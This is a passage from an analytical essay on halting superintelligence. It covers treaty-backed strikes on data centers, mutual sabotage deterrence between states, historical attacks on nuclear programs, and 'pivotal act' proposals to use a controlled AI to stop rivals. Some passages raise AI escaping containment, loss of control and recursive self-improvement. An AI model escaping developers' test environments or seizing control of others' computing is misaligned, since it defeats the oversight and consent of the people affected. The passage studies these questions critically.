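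That figure is within the range of serious estimates of the total risk from AI, and a single data center accounts for only part of that risk. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky would still find the strike proportionate, but someone who puts the total risk at 5% would find it disproportionate and think the treaty's members were gambling with billions of lives. People who give great weight to future generations would accept a larger chance of war, since survivors could rebuild. But that reasoning would justify almost any harm to people alive today, which is the same problem that Bostrom's astronomical numbers raised.

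Apart from the estimate of deaths in a war with Russia, these figures are invented. They also assume that the allies know what is inside the building. If there is a one-in-three chance that it is an ordinary data center, the minimum risk needed to justify a strike rises by half. Computers that train a forbidden model look much like computers that run a bank, and American and British intelligence was wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

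Yudkowsky's main reply is that a clear threat would rarely need to be carried out. He blames some wars on vague warnings. He cites one historical view that Hitler took Britain's polite diplomatic messages about Poland as a sign that it would not fight. Yudkowsky also mentions Saddam Hussein's misunderstanding of the United States before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. The Polish example is weaker than it looks, because Neville Chamberlain had publicly promised in March 1939 that Britain would support Poland. Hitler knew about the promise but doubted that Britain would keep it. A government that saw superintelligence as a fantasy might similarly doubt that anyone would risk nuclear war over a data center, however clear the allies' threat was.

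Proportionality also applies to the people at the site, who include technicians, guards and cleaners, nearly all of them civilians. Under the draft, members are to minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The laws of war are stricter, since they forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with its military advantage. If one data center might kill everyone, almost no number of civilian deaths would count as excessive, so this limit would do little to restrain a state that believed in the danger.

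### Authority over countries that never signed

A treaty does not normally create duties for countries that have not agreed to it. Under the draft, countries that refused to sign would lose the right to own large clusters and could face attack for building one. Its supporters reply that a government that builds superintelligence also imposes a risk of death on the rest of the world without its consent. Stop AI makes the same complaint about companies. This is a strong argument for some worldwide rule, but it doesn't show that the United States and China should write and enforce it.

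The Security Council can impose duties on every member of the United Nations. It put sanctions on North Korea after the country's 2006 nuclear test, even though the country had already left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. If the Council authorized a strike on a data center, the strike would have about as much legal authority as international force ever has. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a decision. Yudkowsky wanted a plan that would still work if Russia refused to take part, and the draft lets a single member act without the Security Council's approval and before the treaty's own Executive Council has ruled. The two countries most likely to have carried out the strike would control the later review.

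A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay doubted that states deserve the special role he gives them, since governments often use force capriciously, as when officials make exceptions to their own rules or prosecutors choose whom to charge. The commenter argued that Parliament's force in the English Civil War was legitimate mainly because Parliament was defending rules that King Charles I had broken, rather than because it was part of the state. On this view, whether force is lawful in Yudkowsky's sense might not depend on whether a government uses it.

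Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this by describing an ideal, well-run state and adding that not all real countries resemble it. The problem is greater between countries than within them. A citizen who thinks the police have acted illegally can go to a court that the police must obey, but if the United States bombed a small country, that country could not realistically force it to obey any court. The draft's public statements and reviews would make strikes somewhat more predictable, but still less predictable than a tax bill.

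None of this gives private people the authority to use force. In the English case, both sides at least claimed to be defending established rights on behalf of a large part of the country. An individual who attacks an AI company acts under no treaty, gives no warning that the victim can act on, and faces no review except a criminal trial. A state that acted under the draft would have less authority than one acting for the Security Council, but far more than that individual.

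### Enforcement and tyranny

Yudkowsky uses the history of nuclear weapons to answer the common criticism that only a worldwide tyranny could enforce a worldwide ban. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s expected that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building nuclear weapons. Instead, governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors check nuclear sites without interfering in most people's daily lives. He writes that, for nearly everyone, a rule against spending billions of dollars on an illegal data center would add very little to the law.

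The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation supports his case less than he suggests. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. The world has survived those failures, but Scher and colleagues insist that not even one country can be allowed to build superintelligence. Enforcement would therefore have to be much stricter than in the nuclear system, which avoided tyranny. Their draft agreement would let officials interview researchers, follow their employment and place auditors inside some organizations.

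Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse these powers, and they suggest limiting them through narrow legal definitions, openness and joint control by several countries. Without a treaty, they expect a private company to build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That is also a risk of tyranny, but a company may never manage to build a superintelligence that obeys it, whereas the surveillance would start as soon as the treaty did.

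How intrusive the treaty would become depends largely on whether its ban on research works. Better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed for a given level of AI by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a task that needs 16,000 chips today would need about 22 after six years, and eventually a home computer could do it. Governments would then have to monitor home computers or give up. Scher and colleagues doubt such monitoring is possible and are certain it would be wrong.

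They also wrote the draft assuming it would take effect before AI systems could do much AI research themselves. Once such systems exist, inspectors would have to check how people use existing models as well as watching for new training runs. Amodei warned a year later that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without human help.

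## Sabotage between states

A state could damage a rival's AI project without a treaty that permits strikes on forbidden data centers, and no government has signed one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of such damage could restrain the great powers, much as fear of nuclear retaliation has. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In their view, a state should be deterred from trying to dominate others through AI because it should expect them to disable its project. Critics doubt that this would work, and past attacks on nuclear programs give some evidence on both sides.

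### The logic of mutual sabotage

The argument begins with rivals' fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to neutralize other countries' nuclear forces. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Allies would also be afraid, because the leading state might lose control of the system.

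States can also act on this fear by sabotaging each other's AI projects. Frontier AI needs very large, conspicuous data centers and chips from a fragile supply chain, and most AI companies guard their secrets too poorly to keep out a determined foreign government.

The main trigger for action would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Hendrycks and his coauthors think this is the most likely way for a small lead to become unbeatable, and also a likely way for people to lose control of AI. A rival that saw it coming would escalate in steps, from spying to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers. The last step would be wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to stop before anyone is killed.

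If every state can see and reach every other state's projects, none can expect to finish first, so none has much reason to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out a further attraction. In a race, each side tries to slow its opponent while it speeds up, whereas under mutual deterrence both slow down. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people.)

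Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect this balance to last without effort. They want governments to explain their escalation ladders to each other, keep discussing where the thresholds lie, and agree to inspections. Under the original proposal, states would also build data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them in ways that would alarm a rival. Barnett and Scher conclude that AI projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let a rival government look in and interfere.

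*Superintelligence Strategy* denies, in a list of questions and answers, that it advocates attacking other countries' AI facilities. It compares its authors to Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. The comparison fits the part of the paper that predicts how states will behave. But the paper also recommends that states prepare for sabotage and make the threat of it more credible, and a critic can reasonably hold the authors responsible for that advice.

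The nuclear comparison is also imperfect because under MAIM the saboteur acts first, against a country that has attacked no one. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack and succeeds if nobody ever fires. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and say American action against Iran's nuclear program is the better parallel. They argue that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression and that sabotage is a form of self-defense. Like the case for the treaty's airstrikes, this claim is hard to reconcile with the legal and just-war tests for anticipatory force, and under MAIM each state would also judge for itself whether its sabotage was justified.

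### Red lines and what rivals can see

A threat to respond when someone crosses a line works best if both sides can tell where the line is. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has such a line, because nobody could mistake a nuclear attack for something else, but that AI development has no comparable event.

David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft treaty, takes this further in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that gives only his own views. He argues that AI already speeds up AI research and that the speedup will probably grow smoothly, so a state could approach full automation in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. A model built to write ordinary software also tends to become better at AI research, whether or not its developers intended that. If a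 recursion moved quickly, a rival that waited for it to start would act too late. Amodei's warning in late 2026 that AI might soon build its own successors suggests that the start of such a recursion may not be far off.

Even a clear line is of little use if a state can't tell when its rival has crossed it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might count chips and data centers correctly but miss a better algorithm. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 by the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which cost far less to develop than its American competitors. Monitoring is harder because several companies do frontier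 work, often at more than one site. Spying to check on a rival's progress is also hard to distinguish from spying to steal its technology.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his coauthors say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect them.

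Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts, a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. If talks fail to settle what is acceptable, Hendrycks and Khoja argue, a first, mild act of sabotage would show what a state will not accept.

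The reply about vague lines works better for power grids than for AI. A government can easily stay well short of crippling another country's power supply, because it gains nothing in peacetime by coming close. An AI company earns money by building a slightly better model than its competitors, so it is always moving toward the line, wherever that is. Hendrycks and Khoja argue more convincingly that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs make *any* race to superintelligence dangerous, since a state could panic even if it had never heard of MAIM.

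### Whether sabotage would stop a project

A state that detects a dangerous project and acts against it may still achieve little, because software is easy to copy. Destroying a data center does not destroy a model if another copy exists elsewhere, and the researchers still know how they made it. Developers can also go back to a version saved before the interference. Abecassis has taken part in games that simulate an AI race between the United States and China. Players often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both sides carried on at a slower pace. He had not yet seen spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in a game.

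Slowing a project may be enough for someone who only wants delay, but deterrence requires more. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND object that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having rivals destroy it, so it might as well pursue the project.

In a hypothetical case, a state values dominance at 100 units and its project costs 5. If sabotage can only stop the project, the attempt is worthwhile unless the saboteurs succeed at least 95% of the time. If each success also inflicts 50 units of other damage, a success rate of about 63% is enough to deter the state. Abecassis therefore expects the threat to spread from AI projects to other targets, which makes it stronger but also much more likely to start a war. Leaders who hate to gamble might back down at lower success rates, though leaders who think their country's survival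 depends on winning might not.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the policy can be useful even against a state that refuses to give up, because that state must divert money and effort from research to protection. If its rivals react most strongly to a recursion, it also has a reason to choose less reckless methods. Finally, a state that fortifies its project while refusing to negotiate reveals its intentions to everyone.

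*Against racing to AGI* warns that if better protection made projects very hard to sabotage quietly, a rival would have only missiles left to threaten with. That would remove the lower steps of the escalation ladder, which are supposed to give both sides time to think.

### The risk of escalation

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney assigns probabilities to a scenario in which the United States leads in AI and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack American AI projects and set them back by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, which he describes as the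 chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more.

The second claim already includes a six-month delay, so by his numbers the chance of that much slowing is actually 70% × 60%, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. That leaves about 17% for China attacking and the United States not backing down, which might mean a slower race under constant harassment or might mean war. These figures are one analyst's guesses, but someone who finds them plausible is accepting a considerable risk of conflict in exchange for the delay.

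Some countries would have less stake in restraint than others. Russia cannot compete at the frontier, so it has little AI of its own to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja think that such a country might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leaders' systems. The risk of a mistaken attack also grows with the number of states able to carry one out, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If three states could each attack, and each had a 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 14% over five years, 26% over ten, and 60% over the 30 years that a halt might need.

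This arithmetic weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's case less than it might seem, because they want deterrence to last only for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify. They argue that deterrence helps bring about such an agreement, because a wary government will not accept a voluntary halt unless it can detect cheating and respond, and a government under pressure has more reason to allow inspectors in.

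In MIRI's 2025 governance paper, Barnett and Scher consider nearly the same situation under the name "Threat of Sabotage". They rate it against three other futures. In one, countries build the means to halt AI development and eventually do so. In another, the American government races for control of AI worldwide. In the third, private companies keep developing AI with little regulation.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
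|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to halt, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of Barnett and Scher, who favor a halt. They rate sabotage better than light regulation on loss of control and misuse, because it slows AI without much cooperation, but worse on war. They think its stability depends on how well countries can see each other's projects, how easily they can interfere, and how long a country would need to break out, or secretly advance past the permitted level. Repeated sabotage might become harder as each side learned to defend itself. They suggest borrowing from arms control treaties such as the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly over each other's territory to look for military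 preparations, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required its members to scrap warships. Similar agreements could let governments monitor one another's data centers and dismantle some of them, which would lengthen the time needed to break out. Enough such changes would bring the scenario close to the halt they prefer.

They also note that deterrence cannot solve the whole problem, because even if the United States and China stopped fearing each other, both countries could still rush to build superintelligence for the money, and it could still be misaligned.

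### Attacks on nuclear programs

Nobody is known to have attacked a rival country's AI project to stop that country from building superintelligence, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programs. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Many people in Israel and elsewhere have credited the attack with preventing Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons.

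For "Revisiting Osirak" (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied Iraqi sources and interviewed scientists from Iraq's nuclear program. She found that before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to build a bomb but had no organized weapons program. The reactor was poorly suited to making material for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors could have noticed an attempt. After the attack, Saddam ordered a secret program to enrich uranium and released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist, from detention to run it.

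The best-known estimates of the program's growth come from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected. He said in 2003 that the program had about 400 scientists and technicians and $400 million before the attack, and 7,000 people and $10 billion afterward. Several weapons experts considered Hamza unreliable, and he was a prominent advocate of invading Iraq at the time, so the exact figures deserve caution. Braut-Hegghammer's account also indicates that the program grew after the attack.

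But she also found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, and that the secret program wasted much effort. The attack delayed the program but also made Saddam want the bomb more. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to make a nuclear weapon but still had none.

The secrecy also hindered Iraq's opponents. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty. Backed by sanctions and Iraq's defeat, the inspectors finally took the program apart.

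Attacks on nuclear programs have had mixed results. In 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that international inspectors later judged was very likely a reactor, and Syria is not known to have started again. The country was poor, it had apparently depended on North Korean help, and a civil war broke out four years later. In Iran, the computer worm Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it might have reached, according to Abecassis, and Iran went on enriching uranium. When the United States and Israel bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, American officials estimated the delay at anywhere from a few months to two years. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026.

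In "Attacking the Atom" (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann reviewed historical attacks on nuclear programs and found that some delayed the target's program, but the gains were mostly modest and depended on whether the attacker knew which facilities mattered and could destroy them. Their earlier statistical study of the years 1941 to 2000 found that states attack nuclear programs, or seriously consider it, when they feel highly threatened by the country concerned, for example because the two have fought before. It also found that states will accept substantial harm to their own interests to do so. This supports Hendrycks's belief that frightened states would act.

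It is less clear that nuclear-armed states would sabotage each other. Iraq, Syria and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons when their nuclear programs were attacked. The United States considered attacking China's program in the early 1960s, before China had the bomb, and the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about it. The Soviets were not interested, President Johnson's advisers decided against an attack, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. China and the United States now both have nuclear weapons. Barnett and Scher's precedents for sabotage include Allied operations against Germany's nuclear work and American cyber operations against North Korea, but they note that most historical sabotage took place in wartime. North Korea has nuclear weapons despite the cyber operations.

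### Slower AI or hidden AI

Iraq's experience suggests that sabotage can both slow a program and drive it into hiding. For AI, the balance between these effects would probably change over time. Frontier projects are hard to conceal at present. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the data centers are too big and give off too much heat to move underground easily, and that moving them would take time that a company could spend competing. A secret project would also have trouble selling its products or hiring openly. So at first, a credible threat of sabotage might well delay projects rather than drive them into hiding. But hiding will become easier as better algorithms need fewer chips, so the threat could weaken just as AI became more dangerous.

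Hidden work is also less safe than the same amount of open work. Outside researchers cannot test a system they don't know about, and employees in a secret military project are much less free to warn the public. Sabotage that delays development by a year but drives it into secret facilities could even do more harm than good, if the fear that led a government to hide its project also led it to skip precautions.

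Abecassis would therefore draw the lines much earlier, around advanced chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. Rivals can monitor these more easily than they can judge how capable a model is, and action against them would stop dangerous AI before it existed. He accepts that this would also delay some of AI's benefits. Deterrence would then resemble the treaty he helped draft, but without an agreement between states.

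RAND researchers have suggested other approaches. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (April 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to prepare defenses against whatever AI-enabled forces a rival might build. A country that can ride out a rival's breakthrough has less reason to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy would not restrict the pace of AI, so it offers nothing to someone whose main fear is misalignment. If it worked, it would also undo MAIM, which requires that rivals can still damage each other's projects.

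Some specialists doubt the premise. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the proposal as an example of the hype about military AI that she finds common among technologists. Others take the rivalry seriously without necessarily endorsing the proposal. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, forecasts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as AGI comes closer.

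No government appears to have adopted deterrence by sabotage as a public policy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted in the TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that it would become the default as nations recognized the danger. Abecassis asked in 2025 why, if the logic is sound, no threats or sabotage were yet visible beyond chip export controls. Covert sabotage may be happening, but a threat can deter a government only if that government knows about it.

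Officials have begun to describe a rival's AI as a danger. In *We’re all going to die?*, Gunitsky (2026) reported in September that China's minister of state security had written that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and that the country's internet regulator had warned about frontier models escaping from the isolated environments where developers test them. Gunitsky does not describe either as threatening sabotage. A government with these worries has the motive that MAIM requires, but it could also negotiate or try to build superintelligence first.

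## Building powerful AI in order to stop others

Some people in AI safety have imagined a way to stop rival AI projects that is far more powerful than the spies, hackers and missiles states already have. The first group to build a very capable AI and keep it under control could use it to prevent everyone else from building one. They call this a pivotal act. It would stop dangerous development in every company and country at once, without the agreement of anyone outside the group. The large AI companies do not endorse the idea, but a milder version of the same reasoning has shaped the industry, namely that a careful company should build frontier AI so that it can influence how others build it.

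### Yudkowsky's argument

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that humanity cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He guesses that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. Even if all the powerful developers held back, weaker ones would eventually catch up, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

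A careful group could build a system too weak to do any harm, but this would not stop other groups from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is also very safe but would not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that while only one or a few groups have AGI, one of them must use it for some very large task that stops the rest. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train most AI models. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses the example to show roughly how much power the task would take. He thinks every real candidate is too extreme for mainstream politics.

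The term is deliberately narrow. An act is pivotal only if it decisively improves humanity's chances, so a discovery that sped up safety research by 1% would not count. A pivotal act need not be destructive. In 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested using AI to solve the alignment problem faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that this would require a more dangerous system than one that only designs tiny machines, because the system would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail.

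Yudkowsky also argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", because an AI that could stop every other project would have to be powerful enough to be dangerous. If the job didn't need such an AI, people could do it now. The group would therefore have to get alignment right on its first serious attempt. He would accept a system with slightly less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That makes sense for someone who thinks extinction is otherwise nearly certain. But someone who puts the risk at 5% expects 400 million deaths if nobody acts. Acting at Yudkowsky's limit would mean at least 500 million expected deaths, and 4 billion if failure killed everyone.

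Even a pivotal act that killed nobody would take a great deal from people without asking them, because hospitals, scientists and ordinary businesses use the same chips. Factories could make more chips, so the group would have to watch the world's computers and keep enforcing its ban. It would become a kind of world government that nobody had chosen. Yudkowsky's own 2008 warning about people who seize power for everyone's benefit seems to matter here as much as anywhere, even though destroying chips is not murder. By 2023 he was calling for governments to impose a ban, which would at least leave the decision to states.

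### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had heard the argument for pivotal acts from dozens of people. Some were joking, but at least a dozen told him seriously that the first laboratory to build AGI should shut down the others by force. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he agrees with them that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if other projects are allowed to continue after someone builds a safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one eventually. But he rejects the conclusion that the first group should destroy everyone else's hardware.

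In his view, the argument wrongly assumes that the group must do everything itself. Before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

Critch's more original point is that the plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. A laboratory that intends to attack its competitors has to hire people who are comfortable with that. Such people will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, which will learn to avoid them. As the staff grows, they will start to suspect each other, especially when a new employee questions the plan. If the group gets a powerful AI, its members will feel pressure to use it before a rival can shut them down, and may do something rash. Critch later added that an executive would have reason to fear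 such employees too, since people who will break into a competitor's systems for the greater good might also steal from their employer for the same reason.

Competitors will hear of the plan, because people change jobs and talk. They will fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, and will try harder to build powerful AI first. A group that foresees this has a strong reason to hide its intentions, but secrecy would make it even harder to reach an agreement with rivals, since no one can verify the promises of a laboratory that hides its main purpose.

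A forum post, *Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics*, sets up a simple game about this. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. Racing brings a chance *p* of catastrophe, worth −1 to both, and if neither races, both get 0. If the AI turns out to be safe, the developer that builds it gets *u*₁ and immediately controls all other AI development, while the loser gets a smaller amount, *u*₂. Assume also that two racers are equally likely to win and that the second adds no further danger. A developer whose rival is racing then gains

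*(1 − p) × (u₁ − u₂) / 2*

by racing as well. With *p* at 60%, *u*₁ at 1 and *u*₂ at −0.5, the gain is 0.3. If losing were nearly as good as winning, with *u*₂ at 0.9, the gain would fall to 0.02, and a little extra danger from the second racer would outweigh it. A developer that plans to shut down everyone else makes losing worse for its rivals, and so gives them more reason to race.

Critch's claims about how staff and rivals would behave are predictions that no laboratory has openly tested. They are still plausible, partly because Hendrycks and his coauthors expect governments to react similarly, by sabotaging any project that seems to seek control over everyone else.

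Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to forcibly disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI has escaped onto the internet, and that these would be better than explosives. But he objects to AI companies planning and building them.

### A pivotal process

Two months later, Critch offered an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He wrote that humanity may well need a drastic change of course, but that many institutions could bring it about together. He imagined a much more secure internet, with a network of devices that would physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one company imposed this on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed and installed a part of it in their own territory. Critch did not predict that a process would succeed, but he thought it was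 safer, because it would change the world piece by piece, and more practical, because it would not constantly alarm everyone else.

Several readers thought this avoided the difficulty. One commented on his earlier post that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The commenter wrote that most people who talk about pivotal acts would be glad to let the United Nations handle the problem, but don't believe anyone can persuade it to. They know a pivotal act would probably fail, but they think regulation is even less likely to work.

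Yudkowsky asked who would run Critch's network, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any adequate plan would be, and that Critch's plan sounded milder only because it was vague. This is a fair criticism. Another commenter, who worked on secure computer systems, asked what the network would do if it wrongly detected a rogue AI in China or Russia. An attack on a building in another country looks much the same to that country whether one laboratory or twenty governments set up the system. But unlike a laboratory acting alone, twenty governments would have had to argue about that case beforehand.

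Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in more detail. He distinguished actions that are unlikely to *cause* a disaster from actions that are unlikely to be *followed* by one. American regulators restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which reduced harm from faulty tests but allowed much more harm from the disease. Similarly, a careful laboratory that waits for approval from many institutions is less likely to destroy the world, but a careless competitor may do so in the meantime. Bensinger supported slowing the whole field by peaceful means, but he did not want to slow the most careful project once it was building AGI.

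Bensinger also thought Critch was wrong to make it shameful to discuss pivotal acts. He argued that if there is even a 10% chance that humanity will need one, people should examine the options openly and look for better ones than destroying chips. His example was to use AI to make working computer copies of human brains, so that thousands of fast-thinking experts could watch AI projects around the world and intervene narrowly when one became dangerous. This would destroy much less property, but the people who chose the experts would have enormous power.

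The dispute is partly about whether change happens gradually or suddenly. A commenter who thought many small improvements could add up to safety gave planned pivotal acts a 2 to 5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger, who expected AI to become dangerous suddenly, thought that if humanity survives, there is about the same chance that pivotal processes will be the reason.

Events since 2022 support Critch's expectation that evidence from weaker systems would get outsiders involved before AGI arrived. By late 2026, members of Congress had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about it. His critics can answer that none of this has yet required any developer to stop.

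### The unilateralist's curse

Bensinger's reply assumes that the group about to act has judged the situation correctly, which is risky even if everyone involved is well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that when several altruistic agents each follow their own judgment, an act that affects them all will happen more often than it should. Standard examples include publishing information about weapons, cooling the climate artificially, and releasing rabbits in Australia.

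*Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem that bidders face at auctions. Everyone who bids on a painting has to guess its value. The person who guesses highest wins and often pays too much, since all the other bidders thought it was worth less.

Suppose that 50 groups could each carry out some harmful act, and that each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it good. The chance that none of them acts is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one does is

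*1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.*

If 50 groups decide independently and each is right 95% of the time, the chance that at least one carries out the harmful act is about 92%. To bring that down to 5%, each group would have to be wrong only about once in a thousand times. Far fewer than 50 groups are likely to be capable of a pivotal act, but even with five the chance is about 23%.

The groups that act will also tend to have unusual opinions. Suppose five laboratories could each attempt a pivotal act with a 30% chance of killing everyone, and they put the risk of extinction without it at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 90%. The two most pessimistic laboratories will think the attempt worthwhile, and only one of them has to make it to expose everyone to the 30% risk, even though the median estimate of the risk without it is 20%.

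Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which discourages people from acting alone in such situations, and discuss several ways to follow it. The groups can share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts. If they cannot talk, each can consider whether the others' restraint is evidence against acting, as a sensible bidder lowers a bid to allow for the winner's curse. They can also defer to a vote, a law or an institution, even when they privately disagree with the result. In the example with 50 groups, requiring a majority before anyone acts reduces the chance of the harmful act to almost zero.

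That result depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. People in AI safety read the same authors and often work for the same few organizations. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a flawed but persuasive argument convinces all 50 groups, and that otherwise each group has a 1% chance of making a mistake independently. Each group is still wrong about 5% of the time. The curse is weaker, because the chance that at least one group acts falls from 92% to 42%. But a majority vote can only reduce that chance to 4%, because when the flawed argument convinces every group, they all vote for the mistake. A group that wants protection from shared errors has to consult people who don't already agree with it.

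The model also leaves out the harm of doing nothing. Suppose an act would be good, but the groups are timid and each has only a 40% chance of approving it. A majority of the 50 will then approve it only about 6% of the time, whereas if any group could act alone, at least one almost certainly would. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay by a critic, observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Whistleblowers and dissidents also act without permission, and a rule of waiting for general agreement would silence many of them.

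This objection has less force for pivotal acts than for whistleblowing. The public can check and dispute a whistleblower's claims, and ignore them if they are false, but nobody could undo a failed attempt to take control of the world's computers. Someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain will reply that it can't be undone either. That is true, but the curse is a reason to doubt their estimate when most other informed people give a lower one.

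### Joining the race to slow it down

No AI company says it is planning a pivotal act. Anthropic aims, more modestly, to be one of the leading developers and use that position to make the whole industry more careful. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei recalls asking himself whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the size of the risk depended on the choices of the people building the technology, so a company that made good choices could make the total risk lower than if it did not exist.

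Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and may have to match its practices to hire the best researchers. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of those practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He insists that the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. It differs from a pivotal act for that reason, and also because Anthropic's competitors remain free to ignore its example.

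But Amodei acknowledges that although the strategy works better for the company in the lead, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Each improvement shows competitors what is possible and gives their investors a reason to spend more.

The history of the industry supports this worry. The founders of DeepMind were concerned about the dangers of AI when they started the company in 2010. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly because they did not trust Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to control the technology. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, again partly over safety. Each group had some reason to think it would be more careful than the existing companies, but together they created three well-funded competitors. Any of them could enter the race without the others' agreement, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too.

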